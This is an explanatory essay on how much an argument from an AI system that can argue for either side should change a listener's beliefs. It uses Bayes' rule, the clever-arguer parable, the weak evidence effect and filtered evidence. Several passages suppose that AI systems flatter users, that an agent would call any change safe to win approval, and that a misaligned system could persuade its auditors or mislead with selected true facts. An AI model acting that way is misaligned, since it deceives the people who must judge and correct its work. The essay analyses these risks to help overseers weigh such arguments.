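# How much to update on arguments from an AI system that can argue for any conclusion

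## The question, and how evidence is weighed

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a competent argument for almost any conclusion a user names. A model asked to argue that rent control helps tenants will do so in a few seconds, and it can argue the opposite just as quickly. Lawyers and debaters have always had some of this skill, and it raises a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. How much should an argument change a listener's beliefs if the speaker could have argued about as well for the other side?

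Suppose a user wants to know whether a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre at busy hours, permanently reduces traffic. The user asks a chatbot to argue that it does. The chatbot names cities where traffic fell and explains how drivers respond to prices, and the user is fairly convinced. The user then opens a new chat, where the chatbot has no record of the first request, and asks for an argument that the charge does not work. That argument is convincing too. At least one of the two arguments supports a false conclusion, and a user who had stopped after the first would have believed whichever side they happened to ask for.

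In *I love to be right*, the newsletter writer Ruben reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent four hours refining a blog post with a language model and found the result persuasive. Karpathy then asked the model to argue the opposite, and it persuaded him of that too. While Ruben was writing about this, Claude criticised a draft of the newsletter so effectively that Ruben almost rewrote all of it in response.

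A user in this position can look elsewhere, but an overseer, meaning a person who must approve or reject an AI system's work, often can't. Suppose an AI agent rewrites part of a bank's payment software and attaches two pages on why the change is safe. The engineer in charge has an afternoon to decide whether to approve it, and knows less about the new code than the agent does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system with misaligned objectives (goals other than the ones its developers intended) could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Ignoring everything such a system argues would be safe in one sense, but it would also lose most of the reason for having the system, so the overseer needs some way to judge how much an argument is worth.

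### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory supplies one. Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise a belief after observing something relevant to it, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true set against the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. In the version that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives, part of a guide for forensic work, the rule reads:

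posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the observation and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes' rule* uses an invented disease as an example. Of 100 students, 20 are sick, so the prior odds that a student is sick are 1 to 4. A test comes out positive for 90% of the sick students and 30% of the healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting the students who test positive gives the same answer, since 18 are sick and 24 are healthy, and 18 out of 42 is about 43%.

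The test is positive for 90% of people who are sick, but the student who tested positive wants to know how likely it is that they are sick. People often confuse these two probabilities and expect the answer to be 90%. It is easy to make the same mistake with arguments. Someone who reasons "If this were true, there would be a good argument for it" has considered how often true claims have good arguments, but not how often false claims do.

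The strength of a positive result as evidence depends only on the ratio between the two rates. A positive result from a test that flags 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy is exactly as strong as one from the test that flags 90% and 30%. A negative result is also evidence. In the 90% and 30% example, 10% of the sick and 70% of the healthy test negative, a ratio of 1:7, so a negative result lowers the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 1:28, or roughly 3%.

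The psychologists Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) apply Bayes' rule to arguments in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. They treat a person's degree of belief in a claim as a probability and the reasons offered as evidence, with the likelihood ratio measuring how informative those reasons are. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it shouldn't change the person's belief, however eloquent the argument is. Bayes' rule doesn't supply the numbers. As the University of Dundee guide points out, the probabilities a person starts with are personal judgements, and the rule determines only how they must change. With arguments from AI systems, nearly all the difficulty lies in estimating the likelihood ratio.

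### Arguments and testimony

When the chatbot makes its case for the congestion charge, it usually offers both arguments and testimony. An argument, here, is a set of reasons that a listener can in principle assess without trusting the speaker. Testimony is a speaker's assertion that something is so, and its weight depends on the speaker's reliability. "Drivers who pay per trip will drop the trips they value least" is an argument, and the user can think it over and look for flaws. "Traffic in the centre fell by a fifth" is testimony until the user looks the figure up.

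The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) sets out the main philosophical dispute about testimony, which is whether someone's word justifies belief in its own right. Reductionists hold that it does not, and that trust in testimony has to rest on other sources such as perception, memory and inference. The dispute matters less for a listener who already doubts the speaker, since that listener will ask about the speaker's reliability whichever view is right.

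Most written arguments mix reasoning the reader can check with claims the reader has to take on trust. If the premises are only asserted, a reader who checks every inference but no premise relies on the speaker more than they realize. For example, the engineer reading the agent's two pages can follow the logic from "all 400 tests pass" to "the change is safe" without learning whether the tests passed.

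In Hahn and colleagues' model, such a report depends on whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable, and the listener averages over the possibilities for the source. This gives a smaller likelihood ratio than a fully reliable source would. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is reliable, and that an unreliable source would make the same report whether or not the claim is true. Suppose also that the reported evidence is as strong as possible, so a reliable source would report it only if the claim were true. The report is then certain if the claim is true, but has probability 0.4 if the claim is false, because only an unreliable source would make it. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5, which takes a listener from even odds to about 71%. Even if the source reports more impressive evidence, the listener's confidence can rise further only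 with more trust in the source or a look at the evidence itself.

People's intuitions follow this pattern to some extent. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues in which one person argued, for instance, that a drug was safe because studies had found no side effects. The speaker cited either one study or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced the other person ought to be. Ratings were higher for fifty studies and for the better source, and the source had the larger effect. Fifty studies also helped more when the source was good, as the model predicts. But the students were judging what should convince someone else, and the researchers point out that this may differ from what does convince someone reading a fluent page.

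### Assigned and chosen sides

In the congestion-charge case, the chatbot had an assigned side, meaning a conclusion that someone else (here, the user) told it to defend. It would have argued for the charge on request whether or not such charges work, so the fact that it took that side has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Any evidence in the answer must come from its reasons and reported facts. If the user had asked "Do congestion charges work?" and the chatbot had said yes and given reasons, it would have had a chosen side, meaning one it selected itself. A chosen side may itself be evidence if the choice depends in some way on the truth.

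An AI system's choice of conclusion may not be evidence for that conclusion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what its user appears to believe or want to hear, so a user who asks "Why do congestion charges work so well?" may have assigned a side without noticing. An overseer has a related worry when an agent calls its own change safe. If the agent would call nearly any change safe to get approval, its choice to call this one safe is almost no evidence that it is.

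The best-known treatment of this distinction is a parable in *The Bottom Line* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and exactly one contains a diamond. Various signs bear on which box it is, none perfectly reliable. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp, and there is some reason to suspect that a shiny box is empty. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper, "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" The arguer then fills the space above with signs that favour B, such as B's blue stamp and A's shiny surface, and leaves out every sign that favours A.

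Another person, who is simply curious, lists all the signs on both boxes, works out what they imply, and only then writes down an 85% probability that the diamond is in box B.

The two sheets end in much the same way, but their last lines are evidence of different things. The inquirer's last line depends on the signs, which depend on where the diamond is. If the inquirer is well calibrated, meaning that boxes rated at 85% hold the diamond 85% of the time, then a listener who starts at even odds and sees only that line should move to 85% too, a likelihood ratio of 17 to 3, or nearly 6. The arguer's last line depends on the bidding, so it is evidence about which owner paid more, and it is evidence about the diamond only if the bids are related to where the diamond is. Yudkowsky allows that they might be, in either direction, since owners with a strong case may be more willing to hire an advocate,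 or owners who fear that their box is empty may bid higher. If the owners can't read the signs at all, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Because the arguer settled the last line before looking for reasons, nothing the arguer later writes above it can change how much evidence that line provides.

This reasoning applies to the arguer's conclusion, not to the blue stamp. If the stamp is really there and the listener did not know about it, the listener has still learned a fact about the box. That fact is filtered evidence, meaning that the arguer selected it because it supports one side.

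Yudkowsky expected people to misuse the parable, so he ends it with a warning against turning "my opponent is a clever arguer" into what he calls a Fully General Counterargument, an objection that works equally well against any argument and so lets people keep every belief they started with. If a clever arguer says the sun is out, it is probably still daytime. Someone who applies the label only to unwelcome arguments has also chosen their conclusion first. The follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives a test for when suspicion is reasonable. People who object to a contrary argument usually know the subject and their own side's best points already, so they have little reason to suspect that the arguer hid facts that favour their side. A person hearing about a subject for the first time, from one side only, has good reason to be wary.

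Yudkowsky meant the parable mainly for a person's own reasoning. His example is a driver who doesn't want to pay for new brakes and so looks for reasons why the squealing is harmless. In the comments under *The Bottom Line*, he repeats that this was his main point and says he was not offering a way to devalue other people's arguments. A reader replies that listeners still need to tell an arguer from an inquirer because, other things being equal, the inquirer's conclusion is more likely to be true. Both points apply to the chatbot user. A person who asks for an argument for what they already think does what box B's owner did, and then reads the argument as though an inquirer had written it.

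### Why there is no single figure

Unlike a positive result on a medical test, a convincing argument from an AI system has no single likelihood ratio, because whether an argument convinces depends on the listener as well as the text. A transport economist who hears a chatbot argue for many claims about traffic might be convinced of 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The economist's conviction would then have a likelihood ratio of 3. A newcomer to the subject might find 90% of the arguments convincing whether the claims are true or false. The newcomer's conviction would have a ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence that a claim is true.

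If the economist faced a more skilful arguer, one that succeeds with 90% of the true claims and 45% of the false ones, the ratio would drop from 3 to 2, even though the arguments would be better. The figures also change with the subject. A listener who multiplies 7 by 13 will reject any argument that 91 is a prime number, however skilful the arguer, but has no such quick way to test a forecast of a city's traffic ten years from now. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why the ratio depends on the arguer, listener and subject together. Hahn and colleagues include the listener from the start, since the probabilities in their account are the listener's own degrees of belief.

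In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered ten British policy issues, AI systems changed people's attitudes by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points more than human persuaders did, depending on the issue. The difference was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Competitive debaters in the study had voted for the policy stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and the AI systems were assigned the same stances. The figures therefore measure how far people moved, but not whether they moved towards the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to that question. It suggests that people who begin with low confidence may, like a newcomer, lack knowledge of the subject, which would make them easier to sway with true and false claims alike.

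The listener may also be a machine, since overseers increasingly use one AI model to judge the work of another. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns models as legal decision tools, reviews earlier studies which found that how easily a model is persuaded varies with the subject, and that larger models and those that reason at length before answering are harder to persuade. Being hard to persuade doesn't by itself make a model a good judge, because a judge that nobody can persuade learns nothing from true arguments. A ratio that researchers measured on human judges may not apply to models.

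## What a convincing argument is worth when one could be made for either side

A listener who cannot check an argument still learns one thing by reading it, which is whether it convinced them. The likelihood ratio of that reaction is a simple fraction:

P(convinced if the claim is true) ÷ P(convinced if the claim is false)

If an arguer can defend false claims as convincingly as true ones, a listener is equally likely to hear a convincing argument whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, as it was for the newcomer who found 90% of arguments about traffic convincing, and the argument should not change the listener's odds that the claim is true.

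The fraction's numerator can't exceed 1, so a listener who is convinced by half of all arguments for false claims can never get a ratio above 2 from being convinced. That would raise a probability of 50% to 67% at most. Few people know how often false arguments convince them, because people usually don't find out when they have been fooled. Karpathy's experience with the blog post is a useful exception, since the model persuaded him of two opposite conclusions.

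### Keeping the prior

The blogger Scott Alexander had a similar experience with ancient history and drew a general policy from it in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When young, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals, for several more rounds. Alexander stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, who all seemed to have proved their theories even though the theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit.

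Alexander had in effect measured the denominator of the ratio. If five theories exclude one another, at least four are false, and a reader convinced by all five has been convinced by every false one. For that reader, on that subject, the ratio is close to 1. Alexander concludes that the correct Bayesian response is to ignore how convincing such arguments are and keep the prior, which in this case means believing what professors of archaeology believe.

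Alexander limits this policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases, though he thinks most people would do well to apply it far more widely. He also describes agreeing that an argument makes complete sense and then refusing to admit even the slightest possibility that it is right, which goes further than the mathematics supports. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a 3% belief at 3%. If someone drops that belief to zero, no later evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule updates odds by multiplying them.

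Keeping the prior also works best for people who have a good one. A reader of ancient history can adopt the professors' view. The engineer reviewing the bank's payment software may have only the AI agent's record, say that 95% of its earlier changes were safe. If the engineer ignores the agent's arguments and has nothing else to go on, every change has the same 95% chance of being safe. The engineer then can't pick out the bad changes, and has to approve all of them or reject all of them.

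### What remains when arguing is cheap

The blogger dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that making a convincing argument is harder than Yudkowsky's parable of the clever arguer suggests. For many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make one. For example, a lawyer whose client was seen in London by ten people will struggle to argue that the client was in Paris that day. The same arguer can find a convincing argument more often when the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is a little above 1.

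dkl9 argues that a person who could easily be convinced of false things is "convinced by the wrong things". That criticism is fair, but it doesn't give such a person a remedy. Alexander estimated that learning enough to judge Velikovsky unaided would take thirty years.

The phrase "ordinary resources" is the harder problem for this reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans, and in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it lowered it. Within seconds, AI can now argue capably for false claims that once had no capable advocate.

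*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) models the extreme case, in which a superintelligent system can always find evidence for whichever answer it defends and a human listener takes that evidence at face value. Each possible answer has a score *s*, and the listener's belief in an answer is proportional to e^*s*. The system's evidence adds 1 to the score of the answer it defends if that answer is false and 1 + λ if it is true, where λ (lambda) is the truth's advantage. If there are two answers and the listener starts at even odds, defending the false answer raises the listener's belief in it to 73%. Defending the true answer raises belief in it to 82% if λ is 0.5, but only to 73% if λ is zero. When λ is zero, a listener who took account of how the system finds its evidence wouldn't change their belief at all, since the system would have found equally strong evidence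 for the other answer.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI's greater skill at persuasion is the main danger. Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful, and that its arguments will then give people an undercutting defeater for beliefs they form through argument. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the grounds for a belief don't support it, rather than a reason to think the belief is false. Learning that one's likelihood ratio is 1 is an example. McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, accepts that the epistemic harm is real but expects it to come from quantity, since AI can produce huge amounts of persuasive material at minimal cost.

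An increase in the number of arguments can by itself remove evidence. Suppose people in a field used to write up a case for 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones, because few people bother to defend what they don't believe. Finding a written case for a claim then had a likelihood ratio of 3. If chatbots write a case for every claim, the ratio falls to 1, even if no single case is more persuasive than before.

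Something like this has already happened to job applications, which also argue for an assigned side. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that employers on Freelancer.com, an online labour market, were willing to pay considerably more for workers with customised applications before large language models arrived, but not afterwards. In the paper's simulation of a market where written applications carry no information about ability, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than in the market before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

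Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a labour platform that gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the job posts, and the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%. The fall was immediate and was larger among experienced employers. Employers turned instead to workers' job histories, which a writing tool can't improve so easily.

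A tailored letter was informative largely because it took effort to write, and it lost that value once writing one no longer did. Arguments can also be informative because they can fail when the facts are against them and the listener is able to notice. No chatbot can keep a customer convinced that a restaurant is open on Mondays once the customer has called and heard that it isn't. This part of dkl9's reply still applies when arguments take little effort to make, but it holds up well where listeners can catch false arguments and badly in subjects like Velikovsky's, where most of them can't. Experiments with AI persuaders, which a later section covers, give some idea of how large an advantage true claims have in practice.

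### Judging an argument by what the arguer could have produced

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2019, proposed asking whether a case is stronger or weaker than expected, which is more informative than recording only whether it succeeded. If it is weaker, the listener should become less confident in the claim, even though the argument was in its favour. Caplan gives the example of a brilliant friend who kept sending links in support of a political movement. The links were so unimpressive that Caplan's opinion of the movement fell. Caplan reasoned that if someone that clever couldn't find anything better, there probably wasn't anything better.

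Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tests when it occurs. In its "Stick Contest", a judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. A contestant who can see all five sticks shows the judge one of them. The judge knows the contestant gets a reward if the verdict is "longer".

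Suppose the contestant shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this slightly favours "longer". If all lengths from 1 to 9 inches are equally likely and the contestant picked the stick at random, the other four should average 5 inches and the whole set 5.2. But if the contestant picked the longest stick, the other four lie between 1 and 6 inches, so they should average 3.5 inches and the whole set only 4. On these assumptions, any longest stick shorter than about 7.7 inches is evidence for "shorter".

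Barnett and colleagues asked 723 participants which stick they expected a contestant to show first, then had them act as judge. Two thirds expected the strongest evidence. When these people saw a weak stick, such as the 6-inch one, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the remaining third, who expected contestants to hold something back, the average was 50.1, so the weak stick had no effect. The researchers didn't assign these expectations at random, and they acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how attentive they were. Still, the result matches their model's prediction that weak evidence backfires when listeners think it is the speaker's best.

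The same reasoning applies to arguments if the listener can score how persuasive each one is. Suppose one arguer's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, both for true claims and for false ones, and that the mean is 0.5 higher for true claims. With zero at the midpoint, true claims average +0.25 and false claims −0.25. The likelihood ratio at a score *x* is the height of the true-claim curve divided by the height of the false-claim curve, which simplifies to e^(0.5*x*).

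A score of 1 then has a ratio of 1.65, and a score of −1 has a ratio of 0.61. These figures assume that the listener knows how skilful the arguer is. A listener who doesn't know can't tell whether a high score comes from a true claim or a skilful arguer. If this uncertainty adds a variance of 3 to the original variance of 1, the formula becomes e^(0.5*x/4), and the ratios for the same scores are 1.13 and 0.88, much closer to 1.

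| What the listener knows about the arguer's skill | Score | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, with the midpoint at 0 | 1 | 1.65 | 62% |
| Known, with the midpoint at 0 | −1 | 0.61 | 38% |
| Uncertain (variance of 3 added) | 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Uncertain (variance of 3 added) | −1 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Known to be 2 points higher, with the midpoint at 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 38% |

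In the last row, the listener has learned that this arguer scores 2 points higher than the original one, for true and false claims alike. A score of 1 is now poor, and the same argument that would have raised the listener's belief to 62% lowers it to 38%. People who switch to an unfamiliar AI model are in the situation the uncertain rows describe, and a good argument should move them less than it would if they knew what the model usually produces.

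In a comment on Caplan's post, Kevin Jackson objected that the same link would count against the movement if a brilliant friend sent it and in its favour if a fool did. The link's content is worth the same in both cases. The difference comes from the sender's choice, which is evidence about what else that person was able to find. A reader who gets the link from both people should count its content only once.

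Peter Gerdes objected that people almost never present the best case they can, since what they post online depends largely on how it affects their social standing. A chatbot asked for the strongest possible case comes closer to meeting Caplan's condition, but its developer may have trained it to hold back on the subject, or the user may have asked for only a paragraph. In either case, a thin argument is poor evidence about whether the claim is true.

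The forum post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* suggests that people judge a set of arguments by its average quality, so adding weak ones makes the whole less persuasive. The post partly justifies this on the grounds that someone who gives a bad argument probably has poor judgement, so their better-sounding arguments may have hidden flaws too. This applies less to a chatbot told to give ten reasons, because it will do so even if it has fewer good ones, and the weak ones mostly reflect the number the user asked for.

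### Why a listener can't expect to be persuaded

If a weak case didn't count against a claim, a listener could become more confident in anything simply by asking for arguments. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains why this is impossible for someone who reasons correctly. Let H be the claim and E the event that the argument convinces the listener. The claim is true either together with E or without it, so

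P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the listener's belief before hearing the argument, and the right side is the average of the two beliefs the listener might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. The two sides must be equal, so if success would raise the listener's belief, failure has to lower it.

If the listener counts any score above zero as convincing, the arguer in the first row of the table convinces them of about 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A listener who starts out 50% confident in a claim rises to 60% if the argument is convincing and falls to 40% if it isn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so their average confidence is still 50%.

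Now suppose the arguer is 2 points better and the listener's threshold stays at zero. The arguer convinces the listener of 98.8% of true claims and 96% of false ones. The arguer succeeds about 97% of the time, but success raises the listener's belief only to 50.7%, while failure lowers it to 23%. The listener's belief still averages 50%, but nearly all the information now comes from the rare failures. The same would be true of a highly persuasive AI system if the listener's threshold were fixed. The listener should barely update when the system makes a convincing argument, and should update much more when it fails to.

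Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite error with the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, and they took a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. A chatbot user does the same thing on a small scale by counting a strong argument as support for a favourite theory but blaming a weak one on the chatbot's poor performance.

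Arguments can still be useful under this rule, because it concerns what listeners should expect given their own uncertainty. In the example with rates of 60% and 40%, the listener's belief on average rises to 52% if the claim is true and falls to 48% if it is false. The listener can't know beforehand which way their belief will move.

### Setting aside arguments one cannot answer

Alexander's policy has a counterpart in philosophy, where the dispute is about knowledge instead of probability. In a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, Saul Kripke presented what philosophers now call the dogmatism paradox, which Gilbert Harman later put into print. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car. If I know that my car is in the car park, then any evidence that it isn't must be misleading, since it points to something false. I should disregard evidence that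 I know is misleading. So if my reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like mine towed away, it seems I should ignore both him and the call from the towing company.

Nearly everyone finds this conclusion absurd. Harman answered that new evidence can make a person lose knowledge. Before Doug spoke, I knew that any report like his would be misleading. Once he has spoken, I may no longer know where my car is, so I can no longer dismiss what he said. Most epistemologists accepted this, but Kripke noticed that it doesn't stop someone who still knows, or thinks they know, from avoiding the evidence in the first place. For instance, they could never ask the chatbot for the other side.

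Harman's solution also leaves out weak evidence. If I know that a coin is fair and it lands heads twenty times in a row, I may still know that it is fair, but it would be dogmatic to ignore the run. Degrees of belief make this case easier to handle, because the run has a likelihood ratio and should lower my confidence by some amount, whether or not I still know that the coin is fair.

Decision theory gives a reason not to avoid evidence. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out a theorem that an informed decision has at least as much expected value, judged beforehand, as an uninformed one. I. J. Good proved a version of it in 1967, assuming that the evidence takes almost no time, money or effort to get. If the theorem held without exception, refusing to hear an argument that was this easy to get could never help.

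But the theorem also assumes that people revise their beliefs correctly, and Alexander doubts that they do. A listener who starts at 50% might move to 73% for whichever side an AI system argues, although the true likelihood ratio is 1. The listener would then accept a bet on that side that risks £2 to win £1, since such a bet is profitable on average if the probability is above 67%. The claim is still only 50% likely, so the listener loses 50p on average on a bet they would have turned down before hearing the argument. Hearing arguments can therefore leave people worse off if they overreact, and not listening may be the better policy for them.

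The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further and accepts the conclusion that most people find absurd. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), a summary of his 2018 book, he defines open-mindedness as being willing to lose confidence if, after spending time with an argument, one finds every step compelling and can't locate a flaw. Fantl argues that people can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even while facing an argument against it that they can't fault. They then also know that the argument is misleading, and they should disregard arguments they know to be misleading, so they sometimes shouldn't be open-minded. One example he gives is knowing that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy.

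Fantl thinks amateurs are sometimes better placed than experts to dismiss an argument without finding a flaw in it. An amateur can reason that the argument was bound to impress someone who doesn't understand the subject, and that an expert would probably find the mistake. In the terms used here, the argument would seem flawless to the amateur whether or not it was sound, so its seeming flawless has a likelihood ratio near 1. An expert would expect to find the flaw in a bad argument, so not finding one is stronger evidence that the argument is sound.

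Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions this claim about amateurs. As Fantl reports the objection, an amateur could instead reason that an expert who found the argument flawless should lose confidence, and that the amateur should do what an expert in the same position would do. Fantl agrees that amateurs may have to back down if they learn that an actual expert couldn't find a flaw, because that is evidence beyond the argument itself. Otherwise, he sees no reason why an amateur must give in, since laypeople have very strong support for many beliefs, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun.

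This defence works better for the ordinary user than for the overseer. A user who reads an AI-written argument against vaccination can reasonably assume that immunologists could answer it. An overseer checking a system more capable than any available expert can't assume that someone else would have caught the mistake.

### Does the policy protect mistakes?

The obvious objection to both Fantl and Alexander is that people who are wrong can follow their advice as easily as people who are right. Someone certain that vaccines cause autism can dismiss every study as a misleading argument they can't answer. Fantl replies that people can misapply any true conditional. "If the dish contains no peanuts, you can serve it to someone with a peanut allergy" is true and important, although someone mistaken about the ingredients may do harm by relying on it. Likewise, "if you know that an argument is misleading,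 disregard it" can be true even though people misuse it.

This is a sound defence of the principle, but it gives little help to someone deciding what to do with an argument, because the sincere anti-vaccine campaigner and the immunologist both believe they satisfy the condition. Fantl acknowledges that the book isn't a complete guide, since it doesn't tell people how to work out when they know something. The peanut case is also easier, because a cook can read the label.

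A listener can do better with a rule that doesn't require knowing who is right. Before seeing which side an argument supports, the listener estimates how often this arguer would convince them of a false claim on this kind of subject, and how often of a true one. The listener then uses the ratio of the two, whether or not they like the conclusion. The ratio may differ between sides for a reason other than disliking a conclusion, such as one side employing all the good writers.

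People tend to overlook that this rule also applies to arguments they have already accepted. If an unwelcome argument from a chatbot deserves a ratio of 1, so do the chatbot's earlier arguments for what the user now believes, and the user should drop whatever confidence those arguments added. "Keep your prior" then means keeping the belief the user held before any of those conversations. An anti-vaccine campaigner who rejects an AI-written defence of vaccines as clever talk would have to reject AI-written attacks on them as well.

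An AI system also makes it unusually easy to apply the same standard to both sides, since one system can argue both. In the example with normally distributed scores, a single argument scoring 1 had a ratio of only 1.13 when the listener was uncertain about the arguer's skill. If the same system argues for the claim and then, in a new chat, against it, its skill raises both scores equally, so subtracting the second score from the first cancels it. The difference, *d*, has a mean of +0.5 if the claim is true and −0.5 if it is false, with a variance of 2, which gives a ratio of e^(*d*/2). If the case for the claim scores 1 point higher than the case against, the ratio is 1.65, the same as when the listener knew the arguer's skill from the start.

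The calculation assumes that the system tries equally hard on both sides, which may not be true if its training favours one conclusion or it has inferred what the user thinks. It also assumes that the true side is at least somewhat easier to argue for. If the system can search for arguments whose flaws this particular listener will miss, the difference between the two scores may reflect the listener's blind spots.

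A ratio of 1 leaves existing errors in place, even when people apply it fairly. Someone who grew up with a false belief and never relied on a chatbot for it has no chatbot-based update to undo, and no argument from the chatbot will correct the belief. Alexander accepts this drawback. He writes that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. In his view, they can then make the possibility well enough known for everyone else to start considering it.

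## True facts chosen to support one side

An arguer can mislead people using only true statements, which psychologists call paltering. The chatbot that argues for the congestion charge might name three cities where traffic fell after a charge began. A user who looks up all three and confirms that traffic fell still doesn't know how many other cities tried a charge, or what happened there. A later section describes an AI system that misled people even though researchers had told it to use only true facts.

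Confirming an argument's facts gives a listener better evidence than knowing only whether the argument was convincing. The listener still has to account for how the arguer chose those facts.

### Why the speaker's rule matters

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky returns to the arguer hired to sell box B, who can leave signs out but may not lie. He argues that the listener learns both the sign and the fact that the arguer mentioned it. How probable that mention was depends on the rule the arguer follows. Each true sign is evidence, so if the listener considered only the signs themselves, it seems that an arguer with enough of them to choose from could make the listener believe anything.

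Yudkowsky's example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. If the speaker had decided before flipping to report the results of those three flips, the three heads multiply the odds by 8, which raises the probability from 50% to 89%. If the speaker was always going to report every head, the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so the ten flips together divide the odds by 16, and the probability falls to 6%.

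The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, works the same way. One of three doors has money behind it. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it. If the host always opens an unpicked door with nothing behind it, the contestant should switch to door 3, which has the money two thirds of the time. If the host would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to have the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the money, the contestant should stay with door 1.

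### Three favourable signs out of ten

Suppose ten independent signs bear on a claim. Each is favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so one favourable sign has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An arguer truthfully reports three favourable signs. How strongly they support the claim depends on how the arguer chose which signs to report.

If the arguer picked three signs at random and all three were favourable, the likelihood ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4. A listener at even odds should move to 77%.

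If the arguer looked at all ten, had room for only three and picked favourable ones, the listener learns only that at least three favourable signs existed. To find the probability of that, subtract the chances of getting none, one or two from 1:

- If the claim is true: 1 − (0.0001 + 0.0016 + 0.0106) = 0.988
- If the claim is false: 1 − (0.0060 + 0.0403 + 0.1209) = 0.833

The ratio is 0.988/0.833, or about 1.2, which moves the listener from 50% to 54%.

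If the arguer reported every favourable sign, the other seven were unfavourable. Three of those cancel the three favourable ones, leaving four, so the ratio is 1/1.5⁴, or about 0.2. The listener's confidence in the claim should drop to 16%, even though the arguer mentioned only points in its favour.

The table shows how these ratios change with the number of signs that exist. The arguer reports three favourable signs in every case.

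| Signs that exist | Three taken at random | Room for only three, all picked | Every favourable sign reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 1.004 | 0.003 |

With 20 signs, a false claim has at least three favourable ones 99.6% of the time, so three picked signs are almost no evidence for the claim. An AI system that has read thousands of studies on a subject has far more than 20 signs to choose from, so a longer list may not be much better evidence. With 1,000 such signs, a false claim would have about 400 favourable ones and almost never fewer than 300. The system could then fill a long report with 300 true, favourable facts whether or not the claim was true.

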